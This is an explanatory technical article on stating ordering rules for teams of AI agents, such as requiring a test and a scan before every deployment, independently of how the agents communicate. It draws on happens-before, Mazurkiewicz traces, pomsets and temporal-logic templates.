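# Specifying constraints on multi-agent AI systems without fixing how the agents communicate

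## Agents, events and the order in which things happen

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a common task. The people who run one usually want some rules to hold for the whole group, such as that no agent deploys software before it has been tested or makes a payment before a human has approved it. Wording such a constraint in terms of what the agents do, rather than the messages they exchange, keeps it meaningful if they switch from messages to a shared file. Most of the theory for this comes from research on distributed systems, where computer scientists since the 1970s have had to reason about separate machines with no common clock.

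An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model chooses, feeds the results back and repeats, with little or no human involvement. Many of these actions are tool calls. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query or a computation, and a tool call is one request to run it with particular arguments. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard for such requests, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model decides which tool to invoke and when. Nobody can therefore tell from the program text which call will come next, so a constraint has to cover sequences that no programmer wrote down.

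In an example team of four agents, Editor edits code (e), Tester tests it (t), Scanner scans it for vulnerabilities (s) and Deployer deploys it (d). The operators want Deployer to deploy only code that has been tested and scanned since its last edit. Every d therefore needs an earlier t and an earlier s, with no e between either of them and the d. The sequences e t s d and e s t d both comply, because the test and the scan can happen in either order. The sequence e t d s violates the rule because the scan comes after the deployment. The sequence e t e s d also violates it, because Editor changed the code after the test.

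### How agents pass information

Deployer has to find out somehow that the test and the scan are over. There are four common ways.

- Tester can send Deployer a direct message. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small language models, a message consists of a sender, a receiver, the content, a timestamp and a type such as "request" or "notification".
- Tester can write the result into a shared memory or file, which Deployer reads. This needs no explicit messages, but *EffGen* lists three drawbacks: race conditions, in which the outcome depends on whose access happens to come first, a lack of isolation between agents, and poor scaling to large numbers of them. The idea goes back to the "blackboard" systems of around 1980. In a recent descendant, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), agents claim work from a queue and append their findings to a common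 record.
- Tester can report to an orchestrator, a central agent or program that then starts Deployer. *InconLens* (2026) counts this among the most widely used designs: the orchestrator splits up the user's request, assigns the parts to workers, watches their progress and decides when to stop.
- Deployer can look at the environment in which all of them act, and notice, say, a fresh test report next to the code. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) counts such inference from observed behaviour and states of the environment as communication too.

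Real systems mix these. *BusMA* (2026) gives every agent its own queue of incoming messages and also keeps a shared history of all messages. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic that relied almost entirely on the environment. Sixteen agents worked through a shared code repository, with no orchestrator and no direct messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the repository, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the later one to choose again. The agents still overwrote each other's changes when they all ran into the same bug.

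Teams also change the mechanism halfway through a project. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, recounts how the software company Cursor first let agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file with locks. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the throughput of one to three. After several redesigns, planner agents handed out tasks to workers, and each worker returned a single written handoff when it finished. The agents were building a web browser throughout, and only the way they passed information changed.

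Suppose the operators of the four-agent team had written their rule as "Tester sends 'passed' before Deployer sends 'deploying'", and the team then switches from messages to a shared file. The agents no longer send either message, so a program that looks for a "deploying" without an earlier "passed" will never report a violation, whatever Deployer does. If the operators had instead required a "passed" message before each deployment, the switch would block every deployment, including the properly tested ones. The rule "No deployment before a test" still applies after the switch, because the agents still test and deploy.

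The same thing can happen in the protocol that carries the tool calls. Clients of the Model Context Protocol used to open a session with an "initialize" exchange, so "no tool call before initialization" was a sensible rule. The July 2026 revision removed both the exchange and the sessions, and each request is now self-contained, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. A rule about which tools the agents call still works, because requests still name the tool, now in a header that a gateway can read without parsing the body.

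For each version of the system, the operators still have to specify which tool calls count as a test and which as a deployment, and through which channels the agents can learn of each other's actions.

### Events and happens-before

In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), the paper on which most later work rests, Leslie Lamport argued that a specification must be stated in terms of events observable within the system. Here, an event is one occurrence of an observable action by one agent, such as a tool call, a write, a message or a decision. If Tester runs the test suite twice, those are two events with the same action t.

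How much to count as one event is a matter of choice. For Lamport, an event could be the execution of a whole subprogram or of a single machine instruction. If a ten-minute deployment counts as one event, every edit comes either before or after it. If its start and finish are separate events, an edit can come between them, and the operators have to decide whether to allow that.

A log records events in a total order, meaning that of any two events, one comes first. Much of the literature on AI agents calls a log a "trace", a word with an older and different meaning in concurrency theory. Lin's team logged all agent messages, system actions and command outputs with timestamps, which was easy because each run used a single large machine. The clocks on separate machines disagree slightly. Even a perfect clock would record unnecessary order, since it would always put either the test or the scan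 first.

A partial order leaves room for pairs of events that have no order at all. Lamport's partial order, happens-before, is the smallest relation → that meets three conditions:

1. If a and b are events of the same agent and a comes earlier, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

"Smallest" means the relation contains only the pairs that these conditions require. Lamport also assumed that no event happens before itself. Two distinct events are concurrent if neither happens before the other.

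Lamport's second condition is stated for messages, but the same idea applies to any way that agents pass information. When agents share a file, a write takes the place of sending a message, and a later read that returns the written value takes the place of receiving it. In a shared environment, one agent's change and another agent's observation of it play these roles. The wider happens-before relation is built from the order of events within each agent and every transfer of information between agents. As in Lamport's original, a → b means that a could have influenced b.

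In the running example, suppose Editor announces its edit to Tester and Scanner, and both report to Deployer, which waits for the two reports. Then e → t → d and e → s → d, while t and s are concurrent. If the team replaces the messages with a file that each agent reads before acting and updates afterwards, the arrows among e, t, s and d can stay the same. Concurrent events need not happen at the same time. Even if Tester finishes an hour before Scanner starts, t and s are concurrent as long as no information passes from one to the other.

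A linearisation of a partial order is a log that lists its events in an order consistent with it. *A Partial Order View of Message-Passing Communication Models* (Di Giusto, Ferré and colleagues, 2022) describes a linearisation as one possible scheduling of the events. The partial order above has two linearisations, e t s d and e s t d.

The order of events in a log does not show whether one event waited for another. Suppose Deployer does not wait for Tester, but Tester happens to finish first. The log is then e t s d, and a check of it finds nothing wrong. But t and d are concurrent, so the next run may produce e s d t. If "after a test" is to mean that the deployment waited for the test, it has to refer to happens-before, not to the order of lines in a log.

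A log kept by an orchestrator can also have events in the wrong order, because reports may reach the orchestrator out of order. Lamport made this point about a central scheduler. Suppose Editor reports its edit to the orchestrator and then tells Tester, which tests the new code and sends its own report. If Tester's report arrives before Editor's, the orchestrator records the test t before the edit e, although e → t. Anyone who checks the rule against this log will wrongly conclude that the test was out of date.

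Happens-before has its own limitation, because it misses influence that travels outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another computer. The system may well place the second request before the first, because it has no record of the call. Lamport proposed that either the users enter the missing information by hand or the computers keep physical clocks that agree closely enough. For AI agents, happens-before is likewise only as complete as the list of channels used to define it. If Deployer can also see Tester's temporary files and the list omits that channel, some pairs of events will look concurrent even though one influenced the other.

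### Violations that show up in finite time

The deployment rule is a safety property, which means that any violation shows up after finitely many events and nothing that happens later can repair it. If Deployer deploys untested code, testing that code the next morning does not undo the violation.

Lamport's paper gives two examples of requirements for processes that take turns using a single resource. One is that the process holding the resource must release it before another can get it. This is a safety property, because a record shows the violation as soon as a second process is granted the resource too early. Another is that every request is eventually granted, provided that every holder eventually releases the resource. No finite record can violate this requirement, because the grant could still come later. The same is true of "Tester eventually tests every edit" in the four-agent team.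 Operators who want to be able to detect a violation can turn this into a safety property by adding a bound, as in "Tester tests every edit before Editor has made ten more".

The difference matters in practice because of monitors, which are programs that read events as they occur and report or prevent violations. A monitor can enforce the deployment rule by refusing a single tool call, provided it sees the relevant events in time. When an edit is still waiting for its test, there is no comparable moment for the monitor to intervene.

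### Why not list the permitted logs?

In principle one could specify a system by writing down every log that it may produce. The number of logs makes this hopeless even for small teams. Take three agents that each perform four steps in a fixed order, where no step of one agent has any bearing on the steps of another. Twelve events can stand in 12! orders. Since each agent's own four steps keep their order, one divides by 4! once for each agent:

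12! / (4!)³ = 479,001,600 / 13,824 = 34,650.

If three agents take four steps each, and each agent's own steps stay in sequence, the twelve steps can occur in 34,650 different orders. A fifth step for each agent raises the number to 756,756. Adding a fourth agent with four steps instead raises it to 63,063,000. Lin reports about ten million tool calls in a single week-long run.

The 34,650 logs are all linearisations of one small partial order, which consists of three chains of four events. They differ only in how fast the agents worked. A constraint that accepts some of the logs and rejects others therefore constrains timing, which is rarely what its author intended. Mazurkiewicz traces, a notion from concurrency theory, make this precise by treating all such logs as one run.

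### Coordination apart from computation

Researchers were looking for ways to describe how programs work together without describing their internals long before language models existed. Gelernter (1985) introduced Linda, a small set of operations that can be added to almost any programming language. Programs in Linda place short records, called tuples, in a shared "tuple space", and other programs retrieve them by content, so the programs don't need to name each other or run at the same time. In *Coordination languages and their Significance* (1992), Gelernter and Nicholas Carriero argued more generally that coordination is separate from computation, and that one coordination language can serve every kind of collaboration, including between programs that run on different days and communicate through files. Their critics Kenneth Kahn and Mark Miller preferred a single language with a single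 way to communicate. Gelernter and Carriero agreed that this was simpler, but thought it more important to be able to connect programs in different languages and on different machines. Linda still requires programs to communicate through the tuple space, whereas a constraint on events leaves the communication mechanism open.

Language-model agents fit this tradition imperfectly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, name three of its assumptions that these agents violate. An agent may respond differently to the same input because its output is randomly sampled. Its messages are ordinary prose with no guaranteed format. The meaning of what the agents tell each other can also drift over several rounds without an obvious error at any step.

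Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, deal with the randomness by treating every model call, tool call and human decision as a closed box. Their language can require a tool call to come causally after a human approval, and it guarantees that order whatever the model produces, but not that the approval was wise. The deployment rule has the same limit. It ensures that a test took place after the last edit, but a test suite that checks nothing also counts as t, and so does a failed run unless the operators define t to require a pass. Prose and drift are easier to exclude, because the operators can tie t to the tool call that runs the tests and ignore whatever Tester writes about it.

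## Traces: treating runs as the same when only independent actions change places

The logs e t s d and e s t d of the four-agent team differ only in whether the test or the scan came first. A Mazurkiewicz trace groups all logs that differ only in the order of independent actions, meaning actions whose order makes no difference. The operators first have to declare which actions are independent.

*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking the tool calls of language-model agents, instead uses "trace" to mean a single log. The log is a finite sequence of calls, each with a tool name, arguments, a result and a position.

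### Independent actions and swaps

The starting point is a finite set of actions, called the alphabet. Here it is {e, t, s, d}. An independence relation I is a set of pairs of actions from the alphabet that is

- symmetric: if a is independent of b, then b is independent of a;
- irreflexive: no action is independent of itself.

All pairs of actions outside I are dependent. Every action is therefore dependent on itself, so two runs of the test suite are always ordered. In the running example, the operators declare only the test and the scan independent, so I = {(t, s), (s, t)}.

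The swap rule permits exchanging two neighbouring events in a log if their actions are independent. With u and v standing for whatever comes before and after them,

u a b v ~ u b a v whenever (a, b) is in I.

Two logs are equivalent if a finite number of swaps, possibly zero, turns one into the other. A trace consists of a log and all the logs equivalent to it.

The trace of e t s d is {e t s d, e s t d}. It has no other members because e and d are dependent on every action. The log e t e s d is the only member of its trace, because the second edit always separates t and s. The log e t s e s t d, which has two rounds of editing and checking, belongs to a trace of four logs, because the test and the scan can occur in either order in each round. If each of the four actions occurs once, there are 24 possible logs. The test and the scan are adjacent in 12 of them, which form six traces of two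 logs each. Each of the other 12 is the only member of its trace, so there are 18 traces in all.

In a Petri net, a standard model of concurrent systems, one can prove that such swaps are harmless. A Petri net has places, which may hold a token, and transitions, which take tokens from some places and put tokens in others. In *Introduction to Trace Theory* (1995), Mazurkiewicz counts two transitions as independent if they share no neighbouring place. Such transitions remove and add the same tokens in either order. So if one log of a trace is possible, all of them are, and they all lead to the same state. Tool calls don't come with this guarantee, so the operators have to justify their declaration in some other way.

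### A trace as a partial order

A trace can also be represented as a single partial order. Muscholl (2015), in *Automated Synthesis of Distributed Controllers*, constructs this order from any one of the trace's logs. Each position in the log becomes an event. An earlier event is ordered before a later one if their actions are dependent, or if a chain of such dependencies leads from the first to the second.

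For the log e t s d, the construction gives arrows from e to t, s and d, and from t and s to d, but none between t and s. Drawn on paper, this is a diamond with e at the bottom, t and s side by side above it, and d at the top. The log e s t d gives the same diamond.

Since an action can occur more than once, each event carries a label that gives its action. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, lists three conditions under which a labelled partial order is a trace:

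1. Every event has only finitely many events before it.
2. If one event comes directly before another, with no event between them, their actions are dependent.
3. If the actions of two events are dependent, one of the events comes before the other.

The first condition matters only for infinite runs. The second rules out unnecessary order, such as an arrow from t to s in the diamond. The third rules out missing order, such as a diamond with no arrow between t and d. The linearisations of the partial order are exactly the logs in the trace, so the two descriptions carry the same information. *Coarser Equivalences for Causal Concurrency* (2022) calls the partial order a "sound and complete representation" of the class of logs.

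The arrows in a trace come from dependence, while happens-before comes from the passing of information, so the two orders can differ. If Tester finishes before Deployer acts but no information passes from one to the other, the trace still has an arrow from t to d because the two actions are dependent, but the events are concurrent under happens-before. The orders agree only if information passes wherever one dependent action follows another.

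To define race conditions in a program with several concurrent threads, Muscholl treats two actions as dependent if the same thread performs them or if they acquire or release the same lock. A race is then a pair of accesses to the same variable, at least one of them a write, that the resulting order leaves unordered. To determine whether two executions compute the same values, Muscholl uses a different relation, in which two actions are dependent if they belong to the same thread, or if they access the same variable and at least one is a write. The same log can therefore belong to different traces, depending on which question the relation was chosen to answer.

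### The projection test

Comparing the projections of two long logs is a quicker way to check whether they are equivalent than looking for a series of swaps between them. The projection of a log onto a set of actions is what remains after deleting all other actions. Two logs are equivalent exactly when they have the same projection onto every set of pairwise dependent actions.

In the example, the largest such sets are {e, t, d} and {e, s, d}. Both e t s d and e s t d project to e t d on the first set and e s d on the second, so they are equivalent. The logs e t s e d and e t e s d both project to e t e d on the first set. On the second set, the first log projects to e s e d and the second to e e s d, so they belong to different traces. They should be kept separate, because the scan is out of date at deployment only in the first log.

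A swap doesn't change any projection, because it exchanges two independent actions and a set of pairwise dependent actions contains at most one of them. For the other direction, suppose that two logs w and w′ have the same projection onto every such set, and let a be the first action of w. The set {a} is one of these sets, so a also occurs in w′. Every action b that comes before the first a in w′ must be independent of a, because otherwise the projection onto {a, b} would start with a in w and with b in w′. Swaps can therefore move that a to the front of w′. We then remove the a at the front of both logs and repeat the argument until nothing is left.

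Checking some of the sets is enough if each dependent pair lies inside at least one of the chosen sets and each action belongs to at least one. Such a selection covers the dependence relation. *Reachability in Trace-Pushdown Systems* (2025) uses a covering selection, and the two sets above form one for the four-agent team.

Mazurkiewicz compares the projections to incomplete historical sources. Each observer sees only some of the actions but records those in the right order, and the events that several observers saw link their accounts. In the example, a record of edits, tests and deployments and a second record of edits, scans and deployments are enough to reconstruct the trace without a common clock. Mazurkiewicz also describes a method closer to that of physicists, in which every observer sees all the events, possibly in a different order, and only the order they all agree on counts. Both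 methods lead to the same partial order.

### Rules that don't depend on scheduling

A rule is trace-closed if, for every trace, either all of its logs comply with the rule or none do. Equivalent logs can be turned into each other by repeatedly swapping adjacent independent actions, so we only need to check single swaps. For all independent actions a and b and all action sequences u and v, u a b v must comply with the rule exactly when u b a v does.

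For a given independence relation, a rule fails trace closure exactly when it accepts one log and rejects another that differs only in the order of two independent actions. Whether a log passes such a rule can then depend on how the actions happened to be scheduled.

"The scan precedes the test" fails because it accepts e s t d but rejects e t s d, which differs only in the order of s and t. "A test and a scan precede every deployment" passes because swapping a neighbouring t and s never moves either one past a d.

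The full deployment rule requires a test and a scan since the last edit. To enforce it, a monitor has to track which of these checks have been done since that edit and whether a violation has occurred. That gives five states: neither check done, only the test, only the scan, both, and violation. From any of the first four states, t s and s t both lead to "both", and from "violation" both orders stay in "violation". So the rule is trace-closed. Muscholl points out that closure is easy to check on the minimal automaton for a rule, the smallest machine of this type that can decide it. The check is whether, from each state, both orders of each pair of independent actions lead to the same state.

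The deployment rule can also be shown to be trace-closed without using states. Any rule whose verdict depends only on a set of pairwise dependent actions is trace-closed, because equivalent logs have the same projection onto that set. Combining such rules with "and", "or" and "not" preserves closure. The deployment rule joins two of them with "and". One requires each d to have a t since the last e, and involves only e, t and d. The other requires the same of s, and involves only e, s and d. More generally, a rule is trace-closed exactly when a log's projections onto sets of pairwise dependent actions are enough to determine whether the log complies.

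When a rule fails, operators have to decide what they meant by it. If they wanted the scan first because Tester uses the scan report, then t and s are not independent, and the rule passes once they remove the pair from I. They might instead keep I and require the scan to come before the test in every log of the trace. But then some action dependent on both has to come between them, as in e s e t d. The second edit makes the scan out of date, so the deployment breaks the main rule. Under this stronger requirement, Scanner would have to repeat its work for no good reason.

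There is some disagreement about whether to handle this problem in the rule or in the monitor. Leucker describes earlier work in which the rule applies to single logs, and the monitor also checks the equivalent logs and gives its verdict if any of them matches. Leucker prefers to account for concurrency in the rule itself, and uses a temporal logic in which every formula is trace-closed. This seems better for rules about agents, because under the earlier approach "the scan precedes the test" would still look like a sensible requirement to a reader.

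A team can still comply with a trace-closed rule by luck. Trace closure doesn't establish whether Deployer waited for the test, because that depends on the happens-before relation.

### Changing the independence relation

Operators may learn that two actions they had declared independent affect each other. If they remove the pair from the independence relation, rules that were trace-closed remain so.

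To prove this, let I and J be independence relations on the same alphabet, with every pair in I also in J, and take a rule that is closed under J. If any two logs w and w′ are equivalent under I, a series of swaps turns w into w′, and each swap exchanges a pair in I. That pair is also in J, so w and w′ are equivalent under J. Because the rule is closed under J, either both logs satisfy it or both violate it. The rule is therefore closed under I.

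A larger independence relation merges traces and never splits them. *Introduction to probabilistic concurrent systems* (2021) expresses this as a mapping from the traces of the smaller relation onto those of the larger one.

A trace-closed rule can still depend on order. If no actions are independent, each trace contains a single log, so every rule is trace-closed, including "the scan precedes the test". If all distinct actions are independent, a trace records only how often each action occurred. "Deployer deploys at most three times" is then still trace-closed, but no rule about order is.

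Closure is a condition on one pair at a time, so each rule has a largest independence relation under which it is closed. For the deployment rule, this is the relation in the example. Adding e and t would break closure because the code is tested after e t but not after t e. Adding t and d would break it because, if the scan is already done, t d is allowed and d t is a violation. Adding e and d would break it because deploying the checked code and then editing it is allowed, but editing it and then deploying it is not. The two remaining pairs fail in the same way, with s in place of t. To add a new independent pair, operators only need to check their rules for that pair.

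### Where traces came from

The mathematics of traces is older than its use in computing. In 1969 Pierre Cartier and Dominique Foata studied words in which some letters may change places, to give a combinatorial proof of MacMahon's master theorem. Antoni Mazurkiewicz introduced traces as a model of concurrent programs in 1977. *Theory of traces* (1988) describes the aim as reconciling the sequential way people observe a system with the non-sequential way its actions cause one another.

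At the time, the usual approach was interleaving, which represents concurrent actions as a choice between the possible orders. Mazurkiewicz objected that this confuses choices that have consequences, such as whether Deployer deploys the code or Editor changes it again, with missing information about order, such as whether the test or the scan comes first. Both look like alternatives in a set of logs.

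The confusion causes trouble when someone describes an action in more detail. Suppose the operators split the test into a start, t₁, and a finish, t₂. Substituting these into the two orders t s and s t gives t₁ t₂ s and s t₁ t₂, but misses t₁ s t₂, in which the scan takes place during the test. A trace has no arrow between the test and the scan, and if both halves of the test are independent of s, it includes all three orders.

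Mazurkiewicz also complained that interleaving doesn't show what must eventually happen. A system that repeatedly chooses between testing and scanning might choose testing forever, whereas if Tester and Scanner work independently, each will eventually act. Interleaving describes both cases the same way, so its users must add a separate fairness assumption to distinguish them.

### Pomsets, event structures and message sequence charts

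Traces are one of several models that represent concurrency by leaving concurrent events unordered. *Models for Concurrency* (Winskel and Nielsen, 1994) surveys many of these models and gives formal translations between them. Three are similar enough to traces to be confused with them.

A pomset, or "partially ordered multiset", is a labelled partial order in which the names of the individual events don't matter. *Modeling concurrency with partial orders* (Pratt, 1986) treats a pomset as a string whose symbols may be only partially ordered, and a process as a set of pomsets, much as a language is a set of strings. Every trace is a pomset, but pomsets don't have to respect an independence relation. Two runs of the same test suite can therefore be concurrent in a pomset, whereas in a trace they are always ordered.

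A pomset can also leave two actions unordered at one point and order them at another. Suppose Tester runs the tests (t) while Scanner scans the code (s), and Tester then runs the tests again using the scan report. The first t and s are unordered, and the second t comes after both. No trace can represent this ordering. If t and s are independent, the second t is not ordered after s, and if they are dependent, the first t and s must also be ordered.

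With this freedom, a log no longer determines the partial order behind it. The log t s could come from a pomset in which t precedes s or from one in which they are unordered. With traces, a log and the independence relation together always determine the partial order, which is a considerable advantage for anyone checking a rule from logs.

*Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) also applies pomsets to AI agents. It divides the order into an execution order, usually within one parallel branch of a workflow, and a communication order, usually between branches. This helps with a common pattern in teams, where two agents each take two steps and the first step of one must precede the second step of the other. Sequential and parallel composition alone cannot build this pattern, so Wang adds communication as another way to combine pomsets. The distinction between the two orders would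 be unnecessary detail in a rule that should hold under any means of communication.

Event structures can also express that one event excludes another. In *Deterministic Behavioural Models for Concurrency* (Sassone, Nielsen and Winskel, 1993), a labelled event structure consists of events, a partial order that gives the causes of each event, and a symmetric relation called conflict. An event can occur once all its causes have occurred, provided no conflicting event has occurred. Conflict is inherited, so an event that excludes another also excludes everything the other causes.

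This makes it possible to describe when a choice takes place. Suppose running the tests settles whether Deployer deploys or Editor has to edit again. An event structure can represent this with two conflicting t events, one causing d and the other causing e. If the choice instead comes after the tests, there is a single t event followed by conflicting d and e events. The set of traces is the same in both cases, containing t d, t e and their shared beginning, so it doesn't show when the choice was made.

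Every initial part of a run of an event structure is also a possible run, so an event structure cannot single out the finished runs in which Tester has tested every edit. A set of traces can, because it may contain a complete run without containing that run's initial parts.

Message sequence charts are the closest of the three to a diagram of an actual protocol. In the language of Bollig and colleagues, a chart has one sequence of events for each agent. On each channel from one agent to another, it matches the first send with the first receipt, the second with the second, and so on. Suppose Editor sends Tester two notices, and the log records each send as n and each receipt as r. Editor must send each notice before Tester receives it, but may send the second before or after Tester receives the first. The possible logs are therefore n n r r and n r n r.

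No trace over the actions n and r contains exactly these two logs. If n and r are dependent, each log is in a separate trace. If they are independent, the trace also contains r r n n, in which Tester receives both notices before Editor has sent any. Numbering the notices would solve the problem, but the alphabet would grow with the number of messages.

Traces work better than charts when agents affect each other without messages. If Editor and Tester both write to the same file, the operators can declare the two writes dependent, and every trace will put them in order. A chart orders events of different agents only if a chain of messages connects them, so the operators would have to draw the file as another participant and each write as a message to it. The chart would then describe a particular way of communicating, and a team that stopped using the file would need a new chart.

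### One independence relation for every state

Trace theory assumes that if t and s are independent, they are independent at every point in every run. Leucker calls this a "static" notion of causal independence.

Agents don't always fit this assumption, because the same two actions can be independent in one state and dependent in another. Suppose Tester and Scanner pay for their tool calls from a shared budget. While the budget covers both calls, their order doesn't matter. When it covers only one, whichever agent goes first prevents the other from acting.

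Sassone and colleagues generalise traces to allow for this. They replace the single independence relation with one for each log so far. These relations must meet some conditions, for example that equivalent logs have the same relation, since they represent the same state of affairs. Generalised traces can describe the second test run that uses the scan report, since t and s can be independent at the start but not after the first t. Sassone and colleagues show that, under a suitable determinism condition, these traces are equivalent both to event structures and to sets of pomsets. However, the operators then have to know which actions are independent of each other after every possible log, and this is much harder to write down and check than one list of pairs.

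It is often simpler to keep a fixed relation and make the actions more specific. Muscholl's read and write actions include the thread and the variable, so writes by different threads to different variables can be independent, while writes to the same variable are dependent. For agents, "edit the documentation" and "edit the program" could be separate actions, and so could a test with the scan report and a test without it. This works when the difference is visible in the action. It doesn't help with the shared budget, because a call looks the same whether or not it uses up the last of the money.

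In such cases the operators can declare a pair dependent if its order could ever matter. Rules that were trace-closed remain so, but requiring closure then excludes fewer rules. If t and s are declared dependent because of the budget, the rule "the scan precedes the test" counts as trace-closed, even though the order is still an accident in runs with plenty of money left. Declaring a dependent pair independent is more dangerous, because a trace may then contain logs with different outcomes.

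## Stating forbidden orderings and forbidden dependencies

Once the operators of the four-agent team have fixed their actions and declared which ones are independent, they have to write the rules. Most rules about order take one of a few forms, which researchers who study business processes have catalogued. Their language, Declare, consists of templates such as "b only after a", which a user fills in with actions. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most common language of its kind for analysing processes from their event records. A Declare model permits everything its rules do not forbid, which suits agents with unpredictable actions.

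Each template abbreviates a formula of linear temporal logic on finite logs (LTLf). A formula is true or false at each position of a log, and a log complies if the formula is true at its first position. The letter of an action is true wherever that action occurs. The other operators look forwards or backwards:

- G φ: φ is true from here to the end of the log.
- F φ: φ is true here or at some later position.
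- X φ: φ is true at the next position. Y φ: φ is true at the previous one.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true here or later, and φ is true at every position before that.
- φ W ψ ("weak until"): the same, except that ψ may never become true if φ stays true to the end.
- φ S ψ ("since"): ψ was true here or earlier, and φ has been true at every position after that.

In the formulas below, ⇒ means "implies", because → already stands for happens-before.

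| Form | Formula | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence | ¬d W t | Deployer does not deploy before the first test. |
| Never b after a | G(d ⇒ ¬F e) | Editor makes no edits after a deployment. |
| No c between a and b | G(d ⇒ Y(¬e S t)) | Every deployment has an earlier test with no edit since. |
| Mutual exclusion | ¬(F e ∧ F d) | A run may contain edits or deployments, but not both. |
| Required dependency | ∀x (d(x) ⇒ ∃y (t(y) ∧ y → x)) | Some test happens before every deployment. |
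| Forbidden dependency | ∀x ∀y (t(x) ∧ s(y) ⇒ ¬(x → y)) | No test happens before a scan. |

The two dependency formulas are not LTLf, because their variables stand for events and they refer to happens-before, a relation that a bare log does not contain. The formulas for precedence, "never b after a" and mutual exclusion are Declare templates. *Time to Reason* (2026) lists the last two as "not succession" and "not co-existence".

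The formula for "no c between a and b" adapts a template called alternate precedence. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues, 2025) writes the template as G(x ⇒ Y(¬x S y)), which means that every x needs an earlier y, with no other x in between. With d for x and t for y, this would require a fresh test for every deployment, so e t s d d would violate it. Replacing the inner x with e requires only that Editor has not changed the code since the test. This is half of the deployment rule, and the other half has s in place of t.

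The English wording of this rule is easy to misread. Taken literally, "no edit between a test and a deployment" forbids a test, an edit and a deployment from ever occurring in that order, so it would ban deploying any fix made after a test. In the log e t e t s d, for example, the first test might have found a bug, which Editor then fixed. The deployment is fine, but the literal rule forbids it because the second edit lies between the first test and the deployment.

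"Mutual exclusion" is ambiguous too. Operators often mean that two activities must not overlap, which requires a start and a finish event for each activity. If d₁ starts a deployment and d₂ finishes it, the formula G(e ⇒ ¬Y(¬d₂ S d₁)) forbids any edit e while a deployment is in progress.

Declare also offers the same requirement in several strengths. "Response" requires a test at some point after every edit. "Alternate response" requires that test before the next edit, and "chain response" requires it directly after the edit. The log e e e t s satisfies only response, e t e s t also satisfies alternate response, and e t e t satisfies all three.

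The chain templates are risky for concurrent agents. The rule "a scan directly follows every edit", G(e ⇒ X s), accepts e s t d and rejects e t s d, so it isn't trace-closed, even though e and s are dependent. The other two-action templates constrain only the order and number of their two actions, so they are trace-closed whenever those actions are dependent. Templates that ignore order, such as not co-existence, are always trace-closed.

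A few rule templates can describe many processes. Barbaro and colleagues translated a large class of workflow nets, which are Petri nets with one starting place and one final place, into Declare rules that allow exactly the same runs. They needed only three templates: alternate precedence, "at most once" and "the last event is x".

### Strong and weak readings of "never before"

"Deployer never deploys before the test" can mean two things when the events are only partially ordered. The strong reading requires the test to happen before the deployment (t → d). The weak reading forbids only the reverse order (d → t), so it also allows the test and the deployment to be concurrent.

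The test comes first in every linearisation under the strong reading, and in at least one under the weak reading. If there are several tests and deployments and no deployment happens before any test, a single linearisation can still put all the tests first. It lists the tests and everything that happens before them, then all other events. Checking one log matches neither reading, because if the two events are concurrent, the verdict depends on which one the log happens to list first.

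For deployments, the operators want the strong reading, since the weak one lets Deployer go ahead while the test is still running. The weak reading is right when they want to keep information from an agent. Suppose Scanner must not scan after the test, so that the test result cannot bias its report. Then it is enough that t → s never holds. The strong reading would require s → t, which would make Tester wait for Scanner unnecessarily.

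With "no edit between the test and the deployment", neither reading is quite right. Suppose Editor makes a second edit while Tester is still testing the first, without telling Tester. The weak reading forbids only t → e → d. It would therefore allow Deployer to pick up the second edit and deploy it untested, because that edit is concurrent with the test. The strong reading requires every edit to happen before the test or after the deployment. It would reject the run even if Deployer deployed a saved copy of the tested code and never saw the second edit. A better rule is that every edit that happens before the deployment also happens before the test:

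∀x (d(x) ⇒ ∃y (t(y) ∧ y → x ∧ ∀z (e(z) ∧ z → x ⇒ z → y))).

This rejects the untested deployment and allows the harmless one.

A trace always puts dependent events in one order or the other, so under trace order the strong and weak readings are the same for edits and deployments. The operators need happens-before to distinguish the two readings.

If events can be simultaneous, a constraint can also require that one event happen no later than another. *On Three Alternative Characterizations of Combined Traces* (Lê, 2010) gives the example of two operations, b, which sets x to y + 2, and c, which sets y to y + 1. If y starts at 1 and both operations read before either writes, x becomes 3 and y becomes 2. Running b and then c has the same result, but running c first makes x equal to 4. So b may run before c or at the same time, but not after it. Janicki and Koutny, whose theory Lê develops,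 argued that a single partial order cannot properly represent both "earlier than" and "not later than", and used a pair of relations instead. The distinction matters for teams whose agents all act in rounds, each on the state that the previous round left.

### Order and influence

"Deployer deploys after the test" can mean that d appears later than t in the log, that t happens before d, or that Deployer based its decision on the test result. The table shows how one of these can be true when another is false.

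| What happened | Later in the log | Later in happens-before | Based on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer waited for the report and followed it. | yes | yes | yes |
| Deployer received the report but would have deployed anyway. | yes | yes | no |
| Deployer did not wait, and Tester happened to finish first. | yes | no | no |
| Deployer relied on Tester's temporary files, a channel missing from the operators' list. | yes | no | yes |
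| Deployer followed the report, but the orchestrator heard of the deployment before it heard of the test. | no | yes | yes |

Checking happens-before requires a record of who received what. For agents that share a memory, *Parametrizing Reads-From Equivalence for Predictive Monitoring* (Farzan and Mathur, 2026) uses a "reads-from" mapping, which links each read to the write whose value it returned. If Deployer reads a status file before Tester has updated it, the mapping links that read to the old result, even if the deployment comes after the new test. But the mapping doesn't record what Deployer did with the value.

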